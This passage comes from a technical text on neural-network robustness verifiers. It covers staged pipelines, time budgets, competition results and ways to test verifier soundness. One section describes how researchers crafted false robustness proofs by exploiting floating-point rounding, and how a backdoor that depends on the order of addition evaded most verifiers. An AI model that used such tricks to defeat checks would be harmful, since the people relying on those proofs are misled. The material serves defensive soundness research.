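A stage may rule out most of the rival classes and fail on one. For an image of an 8 in Maleki and colleagues' work, a loose SDP proved that eight of the nine rivals could not win and failed only for the digit 2. The full SDP then ruled out the 2 in 42 minutes, whereas running it on all nine rivals took 338 minutes. A verifier that sends only the unproved rival to the full SDP therefore saves almost five hours on this image.

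The order of the rivals matters when the network is not robust, since one confirmed counterexample ends the search. In *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2021) start with the rival most likely to win. They found that this is not always the runner-up on the unperturbed image, so they rank the rivals using bounds computed over the whole perturbation set. If the verifier cannot decide whether a rival can win, their procedure records this and continues with the next. It reports "robust" only if it has ruled out every rival.

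Guo and colleagues added this ordering to four existing verifiers and measured speedups of up to 218 times. With nine rivals that take equal time to check, a better order could speed up verification at most ninefold, so the largest gains must come from tasks with more classes or rivals whose times differ widely. On a robust network, the verifier has to check every rival, so the order saves no time.

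### Why an attack belongs early

A sound proof method cannot settle a violated case, so without an attack, the case goes through every relaxation and reaches the complete search, unless a relaxation happens to produce a real counterexample. An attack is worth running if it takes less time than the share of cases it settles multiplied by the average time those cases would otherwise take in later stages.

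The cascade by Maleki and colleagues has no attack stage, but they ran a gradient-based attack separately for comparison. With pixel changes of 0.1, the attack succeeded on 10% of the images on the first network. If those images take average time to verify, attacking first would save about 15 minutes per image, even when the middle SDP is the only proof stage. It would also have reduced the share of undecided images from 12% to 2%.

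Interval bounds can still come before the attack. They often take less time to compute than one gradient step, and the LP and the complete search need the ranges they give for the hidden neurons, even where the bounds settle almost no cases.

### A worked budget

The following invented example shows how much each stage contributes. A verifier receives 1,000 cases.

| Stage | Seconds per case | Cases received | Cases settled | Total seconds |
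|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 | 1 |
| Attack | 0.05 | 500 | 200 | 25 |
| LP | 2 | 300 | 200 | 600 |
| Complete search | 120 | 100 | 100 | 12,000 |

The total is 12,626 seconds, or about three and a half hours. The complete search takes 95% of that time. Moving the attack before the interval bounds would add only 25 seconds.

Without the LP, all 300 remaining cases would go to the complete search and the total would be 36,026 seconds. Without the attack, 500 cases would go to the LP and 300 to the complete search, for a total of 37,001 seconds.

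These comparisons assume that the complete search takes 120 seconds on every case, but it is probably faster on cases that an LP or an attack can settle. The LP stage takes 600 seconds and settles 200 cases, so it saves time only if the complete search would take more than three seconds on average for those cases. The designer should measure that average before adding an LP stage, especially if the complete search already begins with a strong relaxation.

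Enumeration changes the total more than any reordering. Suppose half of the 300 hard cases have so few inputs that enumerating them takes 0.1 seconds per case, and the other half keep the same mix. Enumeration then takes 15 seconds, the LP 300 and the complete search 6,000. Including the first two stages, the total is 6,341 seconds.

A simpler design tests the size of the perturbation set first and enumerates every small set immediately. If half of the 1,000 cases are small, this takes 6,363 seconds, only 22 more than running the fast checks first. But if each enumeration took ten seconds, enumerating the 500 small cases would take 5,000 seconds, even though interval bounds would have settled many of them in a millisecond each. A verifier can therefore use two limits, one for sets it enumerates immediately and a higher one for sets it enumerates only after the fast checks fail.

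### What existing tools do

NNV goes from sampling through two relaxations to exact analysis, but this order can change. According to its developers' description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, its first proof method depends on the benchmark and may be the exact one. NNV also has a statistical method for large networks, but its guarantee is only probabilistic, so it cannot support a "robust" verdict as defined here.

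The verifier nnenum uses several levels of abstraction, combining zonotopes and simple linear bounds with star sets. Star sets describe the reachable values by linear constraints, and an LP solver finds the limits of those values. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, splits input ranges on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

α,β-CROWN relies on linear bounds, which it tightens by adjusting their slopes, followed by branch and bound. On smaller networks it can pass the tightened ranges to an integer program instead. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, lists settings for the ACAS Xu networks that place the attack after the first bounds and split input ranges in batches of 1,000. After 20 rounds of splitting, the tool switches to tighter bounds, and after 80 it attacks again. This schedule suits a network with five inputs, where the first bounds take very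 little time and many splits are affordable.

Competition settings do not always suit other work. In 2025, a tool earned the same points for a correct answer whether it took one second or nearly the whole time limit, so its developers had little reason to reduce the average time. Benchmarks can also distort the share of cases that each stage settles. For the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a strong attack could break or that basic linear bounds could easily prove. A designer who measured stages on the remaining images would wrongly conclude that attacks and linear bounds are useless.

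Careful tuning may also matter less than it appears. NeuralSAT, which finished second in 2025, needs no tuning for individual benchmarks, according to its developers.

### Changing the method instead of extending the time limit

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage verifier called Hybrid MILP. It runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 on larger networks, then sends only the undecided images to a series of small integer programs.

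The second stage works through the network layer by layer, using integer programs to compute a range for each neuron. Each program represents a few selected ReLUs exactly, with binary variables, and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest. On the fully connected networks, it represents about 48 ReLUs exactly for each neuron in the second hidden layer, 21 to 24 in the third, 11 to 14 in the fourth and 14 to 17 in the output layer. The worst-case time is exponential in these small numbers instead of the total number of unstable neurons.

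To choose the ReLUs, the verifier first solves an LP for the neuron it is bounding. It then compares each ReLU's relaxed output with the true ReLU of its input in that solution, and scores the ReLU by estimating how much the difference affects the bound. In the two-input example with real-valued inputs, the LP solution at (1, 1) has g1 = 1, which is correct, and g2 = 1/2, which should be 0. The first ReLU therefore scores 0 and the second scores 1/2.

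Liao and colleagues prove that the score is never less than the actual improvement from making that ReLU exact, but it can be more. In the example, making only the second ReLU exact does not improve the bound, because the input (1, −1) still allows g1 + g2 = 1.5.

The table gives the share of images left undecided and the average time per image. Each row covers 100 images, and the last network is a convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10.

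| Network | α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | 30 s limit | 2,000 s limit | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100 | 57% (6.9 s) | 55% (18.9 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5 × 200 | 50% (6.5 s) | 47% (17 s) | 46% (930 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST 8 × 100 | 63% (7.2 s) | 58% (20 s) | 58% (1,163 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 56% (6.8 s) | 55% (18 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6 × 500 | 53% (6.4 s) | 51% (16 s) | 50% (1,002 s) | 10% (402 s) |
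| CIFAR-10 | 28% (4.3 s) | 22% (8.7 s) | 20% (373 s) | 11% (417 s) |

On the 5 × 100 network, raising the limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds settled five more images and added about 1,000 seconds to the average time per image, which is more than five and a half hours for each additional image settled. Switching to small integer programs after ten seconds settled 44 more images at about 89 seconds each. A full integer program with a 10,000-second limit and α,β-CROWN with the 2,000-second limit both proved 40% of the images robust.

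The averages understate how long the second stage takes on the images that reach it. On the CIFAR-10 network, it added 408 seconds to the average, but only 22% of the images needed it, so it took about 31 minutes on average for each of those. The two stages' times are also not directly comparable, because α,β-CROWN runs on a graphics card and the integer programs run on 20 processor threads.

Liao and colleagues chose these networks because they are hard to verify. On a CIFAR-10 network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN settled every image in two seconds on average, leaving none for the second stage. These tests also used real-valued networks, so a version for integer networks would need slack for rounding in every small program.

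### How long to run each stage

A verifier should stop a stage when continuing takes more time than it saves later. If n cases are still open, another second on each takes n seconds. If that second settles a share h of them, and each settled case avoids D seconds in later stages, it saves hnD seconds. The stage should therefore continue while

hD > 1.

If the later stages take 120 seconds per case, running an earlier stage for one more second per case is worthwhile as long as this resolves at least one in 120 of the cases still open.

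The results from Liao and colleagues can be used to check their time limits against this rule. The next table compares the time α,β-CROWN needed for each additional image it settled between 10 and 30 seconds with the average time the integer programs took per image. Both columns are calculated from the rounded figures above.

| Network | Seconds per additional image, 10 s to 30 s | Seconds per image in the second stage |
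|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100 | 600 | 69 |
| MNIST 5 × 200 | 350 | 129 |
| MNIST 8 × 100 | 256 | 85 |
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 1,120 | 127 |
| MNIST 6 × 500 | 480 | 757 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73 | 1,856 |

The longer limit saves time only on the last two networks, the same two for which Liao and colleagues used 30 seconds. This agreement is encouraging, but some rows depend on only one or two images. The images settled between 10 and 30 seconds may also be easier than average for the second stage, so the real saving could be smaller.

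Improvements within a stage usually slow down as well. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes a verifier that improves its bounds over many iterations. A simple setting stops iterating around when improvement levels off. But splitting also becomes less effective deeper in the search, so the verifier tracks how much each split improves the bound and runs more iterations when that gain becomes small.

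A patience limit is easier to implement. It stops an optimizer after a set number of iterations without improvement. MathWorks documents a default of ten for α,β-CROWN. The limit avoids some wasted time, but it can stop the optimizer too early if the bound improves in occasional jumps.

Network size also affects the choice. On small networks with few inputs, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) found that computing every hidden range with an LP was practical and recommends using the tightest ranges. Its experiments allowed up to two hours per property, so a verifier with a ten-second limit may need a different setting.

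The final stage doesn't need to leave time for another, so its time limit depends on how important it is to decide a case. ADA Research's program for tuning α,β-CROWN has a default limit of 600 seconds and counts each timeout as ten times the limit. Under that scoring, a setting that leaves one more case in a hundred undecided must save an average of 54 to 60 seconds per case elsewhere to break even. Without the penalty, a setting that stops early on hard cases could appear better than one that solves them.

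### The whole procedure

The pseudocode below combines the stages for an integer network. P is the perturbation set, x0 is the unperturbed input, and R is the number of inputs the network can evaluate per second. The test wrong(x) evaluates the network on x bit-exactly and applies the deployed tie rule.

```
verify(x0, P):
    if wrong(x0): return VIOLATED with x0

    E = count(P) / R              # seconds to run every input
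    if E <= E_now: return enumerate(P)

    B = integer_intervals(P)
    open = rivals that B does not rule out
    if open is empty: return ROBUST

    x = attack(P, open, attack_limit)
    if x exists and x is in P and wrong(x):
        return VIOLATED with x

    if E <= E_later: return enumerate(P)

    B = tighter of B and linear_bounds(P, B)
    remove from open every rival that B rules out

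    for each rival in a copy of open, most likely winner first:
        bound, candidate = solve_LP(P, B, rival, lp_limit)
        if bound rules out the rival:
            remove the rival from open
        else if candidate exists:
            for each grid point x near candidate:
                if x is in P and wrong(x):
                    return VIOLATED with x
    if open is empty: return ROBUST

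    queue = one case (P, B, rival) for each rival in open
    while queue is not empty:
        if total_limit has passed:
            save queue
            return UNKNOWN
        take a case (Q, BQ, rival) from queue
        if count(Q) <= N_box:
            if wrong(x) for some x in Q: return VIOLATED with x
            continue
        for each part in split(Q):    # the parts cover all of Q
            BP = compute_bounds(part, copy of BQ)
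            if BP rules out the rival on part: continue
            x = candidate from BP, moved to the input grid
            if x is in P and wrong(x): return VIOLATED with x
            add (part, BP, rival) to queue
    return ROBUST
```

`enumerate(P)` returns "violated" at the first wrong answer, "robust" after it has run every input, and "unknown" if it runs out of time. The bounds and the LP must describe the integer network, including its rounding and clipping. A designer can replace the final loop with one of the exact solvers described earlier, as long as the verifier checks any counterexample in the same way.

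The verifier would stop at the first size test on the two-input example because there are only nine possible inputs. With enumeration turned off, interval bounds prove the example robust at c = 2.25. At c = 1.75 they fail, and either the attack or the LP with rounding slack leads to the counterexample (1, 0). Neither case needs the complete search.

The order in which the verifier takes cases from the queue affects how soon it finds a counterexample, but to prove robustness it must finish every case, whatever the order. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a search that starts with the branches most likely to contain a violation. If its estimates are poor, this search can spend too long in one part of the tree, so a second version sometimes explores branches it ranks lower.

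### Reusing bounds and unfinished work

Later stages should start from the tightest valid limits that earlier stages computed for each neuron.

Bounds remain valid when the perturbation set shrinks but not when it grows. When the same image is tested with several limits on the pixel change, a proof of robustness for a limit of four steps also covers limits of one, two and three. A counterexample at two steps also disproves robustness at three and four. Starting with a middle limit can therefore settle several cases with one check.

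Branch and bound needs more care because the bounds from one branch do not apply to the others, so the pseudocode copies them. In the integer example at c = 1.75, g1 is 0 and the margin is at least 0.75 in the branch where v1 ≤ 0. If the verifier stored g1 = 0 as a bound for the whole square, it would exclude the counterexample (1, 0) and report "robust".

When the total time runs out, the verifier can save the open cases and continue from them later. Restarting the search from the beginning with limits of 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds takes 150 seconds in total, while continuing the same search to 80 seconds takes 80.

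*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves unresolved subproblems when a search times out and uses their constraints as the starting point for a related query. This usually makes verification much faster, but can slow it down when too many subproblems are saved. A verifier could limit how many it saves, or start the new query from scratch when bounding them all would take longer than the original search. If the new query allows larger input changes, the verifier must also check the parts that the old search proved safe, because those proofs do not cover the additional inputs.

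### How each setting goes wrong

Most poor settings waste time or leave too many cases undecided.

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration limits | Small input sets go to a slow solver | Enumeration takes longer than a proof would |
| Attack steps and restarts | Violated cases go through every proof stage | Robust cases wait for an attack that cannot succeed |
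| LP time limit | The LP stops just before it would prove the case | Hard cases reach the complete search late |
| Neurons with LP or integer ranges | Loose bounds lead to many more splits | Time goes to neurons that barely affect the margin |
| Batch size | The graphics card is partly idle | Memory runs out, or the search continues after a counterexample is already in the batch |
| Total time limit | Many cases remain "unknown" | A few hard cases use most of the time |

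A badly handled time limit can also produce a false proof. When an LP solver stops early, it may return both the best solution it has found and a lower bound on the minimum. Only the lower bound can prove robustness. In the real-valued example at c = 1.25, a solver might stop at the input (0, 0) with g1 = g2 = 0, where the margin is 1.25. The relaxation's minimum is −0.25, so it can't prove robustness, but a verifier that treated 1.25 as a lower bound would report a proof.

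## Testing whether the verifier itself is right

A verifier can report "robust" when a counterexample exists if it treats a stopped solver's best solution as a lower bound. Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic, solver tolerances, or a model that differs from the deployed network can cause the same error. A wrong "robust" is harder to notice than a wrong "violated", because a bit-exact run immediately exposes a spurious counterexample, but nothing in the pipeline rechecks a proof.

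Faults in the early stages do the most damage, because a case that one stage settles never reaches the next. In the hypothetical budget of 1,000 cases, the attack finds 200 violations. If a fault made the interval stage wrongly certify 50 of those cases as robust, the attack would never receive them. The totals would still show 1,000 cases settled, in slightly less time.

### Proofs that fail in floating point

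Before their work on enumeration, Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find false proofs deliberately. They tested MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' integer-programming verifier, on one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network. They then ran the same networks with five convolution routines, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, which use the same weights but round differently.

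A proof can fail in this way only if the smallest margin is so close to zero that rounding can change its sign. Jia and Rinard created such cases in three steps:

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Reducing the brightness factor by another 0.0000001 made the proof fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted image with almost the lowest margin.
3. They changed that image's pixels at random by up to 0.0000002, staying inside the perturbation set, and kept each change that lowered the margin on the routine under test.

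The search covered 32 images from each dataset and five routines, for a total of 320 combinations. It found a misclassified image in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The Winograd routine, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. In the printed examples, the margins lie between about −0.0000001 and −0.0000035 for the other four routines and reach −0.0007 for Winograd.

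These figures show that someone who can choose the image can obtain a false proof from MIPVerify for a network that was fixed beforehand. The search moved every image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so it does not follow that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs in general are wrong.

Looser bounds gave some accidental protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. This protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that is always off in exact arithmetic, because its largest possible input is exactly 0. The neuron's output is one class score, and the other is fixed at 0.0000001. CROWN proved the network robust, but Jia and Rinard found inputs for all five routines where rounding errors raised the neuron's output above the other score. A final layer that multiplies the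 scores by ten million and clips them would make the error look like an ordinary, confident answer.

Szász and colleagues went further by hiding a backdoor that depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. One detector neuron adds 512 copies of 2/512, then adds 2^53 and subtracts it. Adding from left to right gives 2. If 2^53 comes first, each small number is rounded away and the result is 0, which switches on the hidden behaviour.

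An MNIST network with a similar detector had an accuracy of 98.11% when PyTorch ran ten images at a time on a graphics card and 0.11% when it ran one at a time. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations caught this backdoor, and four caught the one with 512 copies. None caught a harder version or a backdoor that depends on numerical precision. The harder version did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, although other hardware could add numbers in an order that activates it.

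Most of these verifiers were designed to bound the real-valued model correctly despite their own rounding, so the failures occur mainly because they verify the wrong version of the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point execution for proofs that limit how fast a network's output can change. For an integer network, the remaining danger is an LP or integer-programming stage that computes in floating point.

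### Remedies and their costs

**Directed rounding** rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the verifier's own rounding errors can only loosen a bound. Jia and Rinard consider it more practical than exact solving. But for a floating-point network, the analysis must also match the precision and order of the deployed calculation. In the 512-copy neuron, every step from left to right is exact, so directed rounding gives the range [2, 2], which excludes the possible result 0.

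According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers guarantee its floating-point soundness only on CPUs. In the 2026 competition it ran on a machine with a graphics card, so the guarantee may not cover all of its results there.

A verifier can include a **safety margin** by proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 but claiming it only up to 0.09999, or by requiring the network's margin to exceed a small threshold. Jia and Rinard warn that a guessed safety margin guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify its own rounding errors.

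A designer can calculate the allowance instead. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about n × 2^−24 times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. With 784 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.005. The verifier has to carry this allowance through every later layer, which weakens the final bound. In double precision, where the factor is 2^−53, the 512-copy neuron would need an allowance of about 1,000. The verifier would then probably return "unknown" instead of a false "robust". The formula does not cover Winograd convolution, because it calculates the result differently.

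**Exact solvers** work with fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard expect them to be too slow for large networks. They add that the verifier would have to derive its constraints exactly, and that the proof would cover only a network that computes exactly. The last objection mostly doesn't apply to integer networks. To save time, the verifier can search in floating point and use exact arithmetic only to check the multipliers the LP solver returns.

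**Integer arithmetic** can also remove errors from a network that runs on floating-point hardware. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of one step and weights to multiples of another. If both steps are 1/16, every exact sum is a multiple of 1/256, and rounding the computed sum to the nearest such multiple removes any error smaller than 1/512. The drawbacks are coarser weights and activations, and a harder problem for some solvers.

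**Checkable proofs** let a small separate program confirm a "robust" verdict. For branch and bound, the proof can consist of the splits and, for each final case, the multipliers that prove its bound. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole perturbation set and redoes the additions in exact arithmetic. The real-valued example with c = 1.25 needs three cases, but a search with a million final cases needs a million sets of multipliers. The checker must also build the constraints from the deployed model, or it may approve a correct proof about the wrong network.

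*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that existing proof-producing methods are each specific to one verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from every tool as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Enumeration as ground truth

Small cases allow the strictest test, because enumeration gives the true minimum margin. A test program can generate thousands of small integer networks, run every input through each, and check that no stage's lower bound exceeds the true minimum.

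In the two-input example with c = 1.75, the true minimum is −0.25.

| Method | Lower limit on the margin | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Integer intervals | −0.25 | Passes |
| LP with rounding slack and integer limits | −0.25 | Passes |
| LP with rounding slack only | −0.75 | Passes, but loose |
| Real-valued LP | 0.25 | Fails |
| Real-valued intervals | −0.25 | Passes by chance |

The last method computes bounds for the wrong network, as a smaller box shows. On the box that contains only (1, 0), real-valued intervals give a margin of 0.75, but the integer network's margin is −0.25. The program should therefore test every box inside the input grid. Each coordinate has six possible ranges, which makes 36 boxes, and running the network once on each of the nine inputs gives the true minimum margin for all of them. On a box with a single input, integer intervals must give exactly the network's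 margin, so even a small error is detectable.

Random networks may rarely produce the values that cause trouble, so the generator should include ties in rounding, negative sums, equal class scores, and values at the clipping and accumulator limits. The complete search has to return the same verdict as enumeration on every case. The designer can also plant faults in the verifier, such as leaving out the rounding slack or swapping a lower and an upper limit, to check that the tests catch them.

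The enumeration should run the device's own code, because a reference that shares the verifier's faulty rounding would confirm its wrong answers.

### Checks for larger cases

When the perturbation set is too large to enumerate, the true minimum is unknown, but every run of the network gives an upper limit on it. Any valid bound must satisfy

lower limit from a stage ≤ true minimum ≤ lowest margin in any run.

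If interval bounds put the margin at 3 or more and an attack finds a permitted input with a margin of 2, the bounds are wrong, even though the network may well be robust. Comparing the bounds with the attack's margins catches faults that comparing verdicts would miss, and it takes almost no extra time because the attack has already computed those margins.

The same runs can test the bounds on hidden layers, since every neuron's value must lie within its computed range. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, checks its bounds against sampled runs in this way. The first layer with a value outside its range is the place to start looking for the fault.

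Substituting values from actual runs into every LP constraint reveals missing slack that checking ranges alone can fail to reveal. At the input (1, 0), the integer network has g1 = 1, which lies within the real-valued model's range of 0 to 1. But the exact weighted sum is y1 = 1/2, where the real-valued upper line g ≤ (y + 1)/2 allows at most 0.75.

An LP that includes all the interval limits should never give a looser final bound than those limits do. If it does, the solver may have stopped early, or the constraints may be incomplete. The looser bound wastes time but does not make the verdict wrong.

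The designer should also send a random sample of early "robust" verdicts through the attack and the complete search. One confirmed counterexample proves that an earlier stage is unsound. If 300 sampled verdicts all hold, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of the early "robust" verdicts are false, provided the later stages would have detected the false ones. The sample is weak evidence about cases that an attacker selects, as Jia and Rinard did.

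Separate verifiers can check one another too. DeepGalaxy, an earlier testing tool, automated this by altering networks and properties and looking for verifiers that disagreed. A related test could use the competition's ReLUSplitter benchmark, which rewrites a network as an equivalent one that is harder to verify. A "robust" verdict on one and a "violated" verdict on the other would reveal a fault. This works for real-valued networks, but rounding could make the two versions differ on an integer device. Agreement between verifiers is weak evidence when they share code. For example, SuperSimple, a baseline tool in the 2026 competition, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN.

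### Benchmarks with known answers

Comparing tools' answers cannot reveal an error when only one tool has an answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark was robust, and no other tool found a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues recount that the result later proved unsound because of problems with an external solver.

A similar result appeared in 2026, when ACT reported all 200 vision-transformer instances robust, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200, and the benchmark's creators warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers because they removed most instances with known counterexamples. On another benchmark, where several tools found eight counterexamples, ACT found one and received seven penalties. ACT's vision-transformer result, which may be real progress,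 therefore needs an independent check.

SoundnessBench avoids this uncertainty by planting counterexamples. For each one, it chooses a random permitted change and trains the network to give a wrong answer there and, at the same time, to resist attacks on other inputs. It keeps the error small because attacks find large errors more easily. It then discards any case where a stronger attack finds a counterexample or the planted one does not work.

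The original benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary instances so that developers cannot assume every answer is "violated". It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

In the 2025 competition, every SoundnessBench instance had a counterexample, so any "robust" verdict was wrong. The 2026 version has 60 instances, only some of which have planted counterexamples.

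SAT ReLU's 100 logical formulas also have known answers. Fifty are satisfiable, meaning that some combination of true and false values makes the whole formula true. Each network has two outputs: the first reaches 1 only when binary inputs satisfy the formula, and the second is positive when an input is not 0 or 1. The property is therefore violated if the formula is satisfiable and holds otherwise.

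The table shows the 2026 results for the seven tools with results on both benchmarks. "Proved" and "violated" count correct answers.

| Tool | SAT ReLU: proved | Violated | Penalties | SoundnessBench: proved | Violated | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
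| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

NeuralSAT had a perfect score on SAT ReLU but eight penalties on SoundnessBench, so passing one of these benchmarks is not enough. The organisers also penalise missing or invalid counterexamples, so a penalty does not necessarily mean a false proof. Agate, a new tool, received 42 penalties on SAT ReLU and 955 in the whole regular track. Its developer says a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples contributed to these penalties.

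Changing what a verifier reports can remove errors. SobolBox received 33 penalties on SAT ReLU in 2025. Its 2026 version handles problems with binary inputs and outputs in a separate search that never reports "robust". It found 49 of the 50 counterexamples and received no penalties.

Vibecheck came second overall and had no penalties in the regular track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and people may not have checked the code line by line. The lack of penalties is useful evidence that the code is correct, but only on the competition's problems.

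The competition does not yet score tools against the known answers, so a false proof can still earn points when every other tool misses the counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore using the known answers as ground truth.

Neither benchmark tests the rounding rules of an integer device, but a designer can adapt SAT ReLU to do so. Each clause in a formula lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. For the clause "a or b or not c", the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The margin is defined as the sum of these outputs, which is the number of false clauses. Under the strict tie rule, a satisfiable formula has a counterexample with margin 0, while an unsatisfiable one has a margin of at least 1 for every input.

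Adding a multiplier of 1/2 before each ReLU turns this into a test of rounding. The weighted sum for a false clause becomes 1/2, which a device that rounds ties upward still outputs as 1, so the known answers stay the same. A device that rounds ties to even outputs 0 for every clause, so the margin is always 0 and every formula gives a violation. If the device rounds ties to even but the verifier assumes it rounds them upward, the verifier will report "robust" for the unsatisfiable formulas, and running the device once on any input will prove the verifier wrong.
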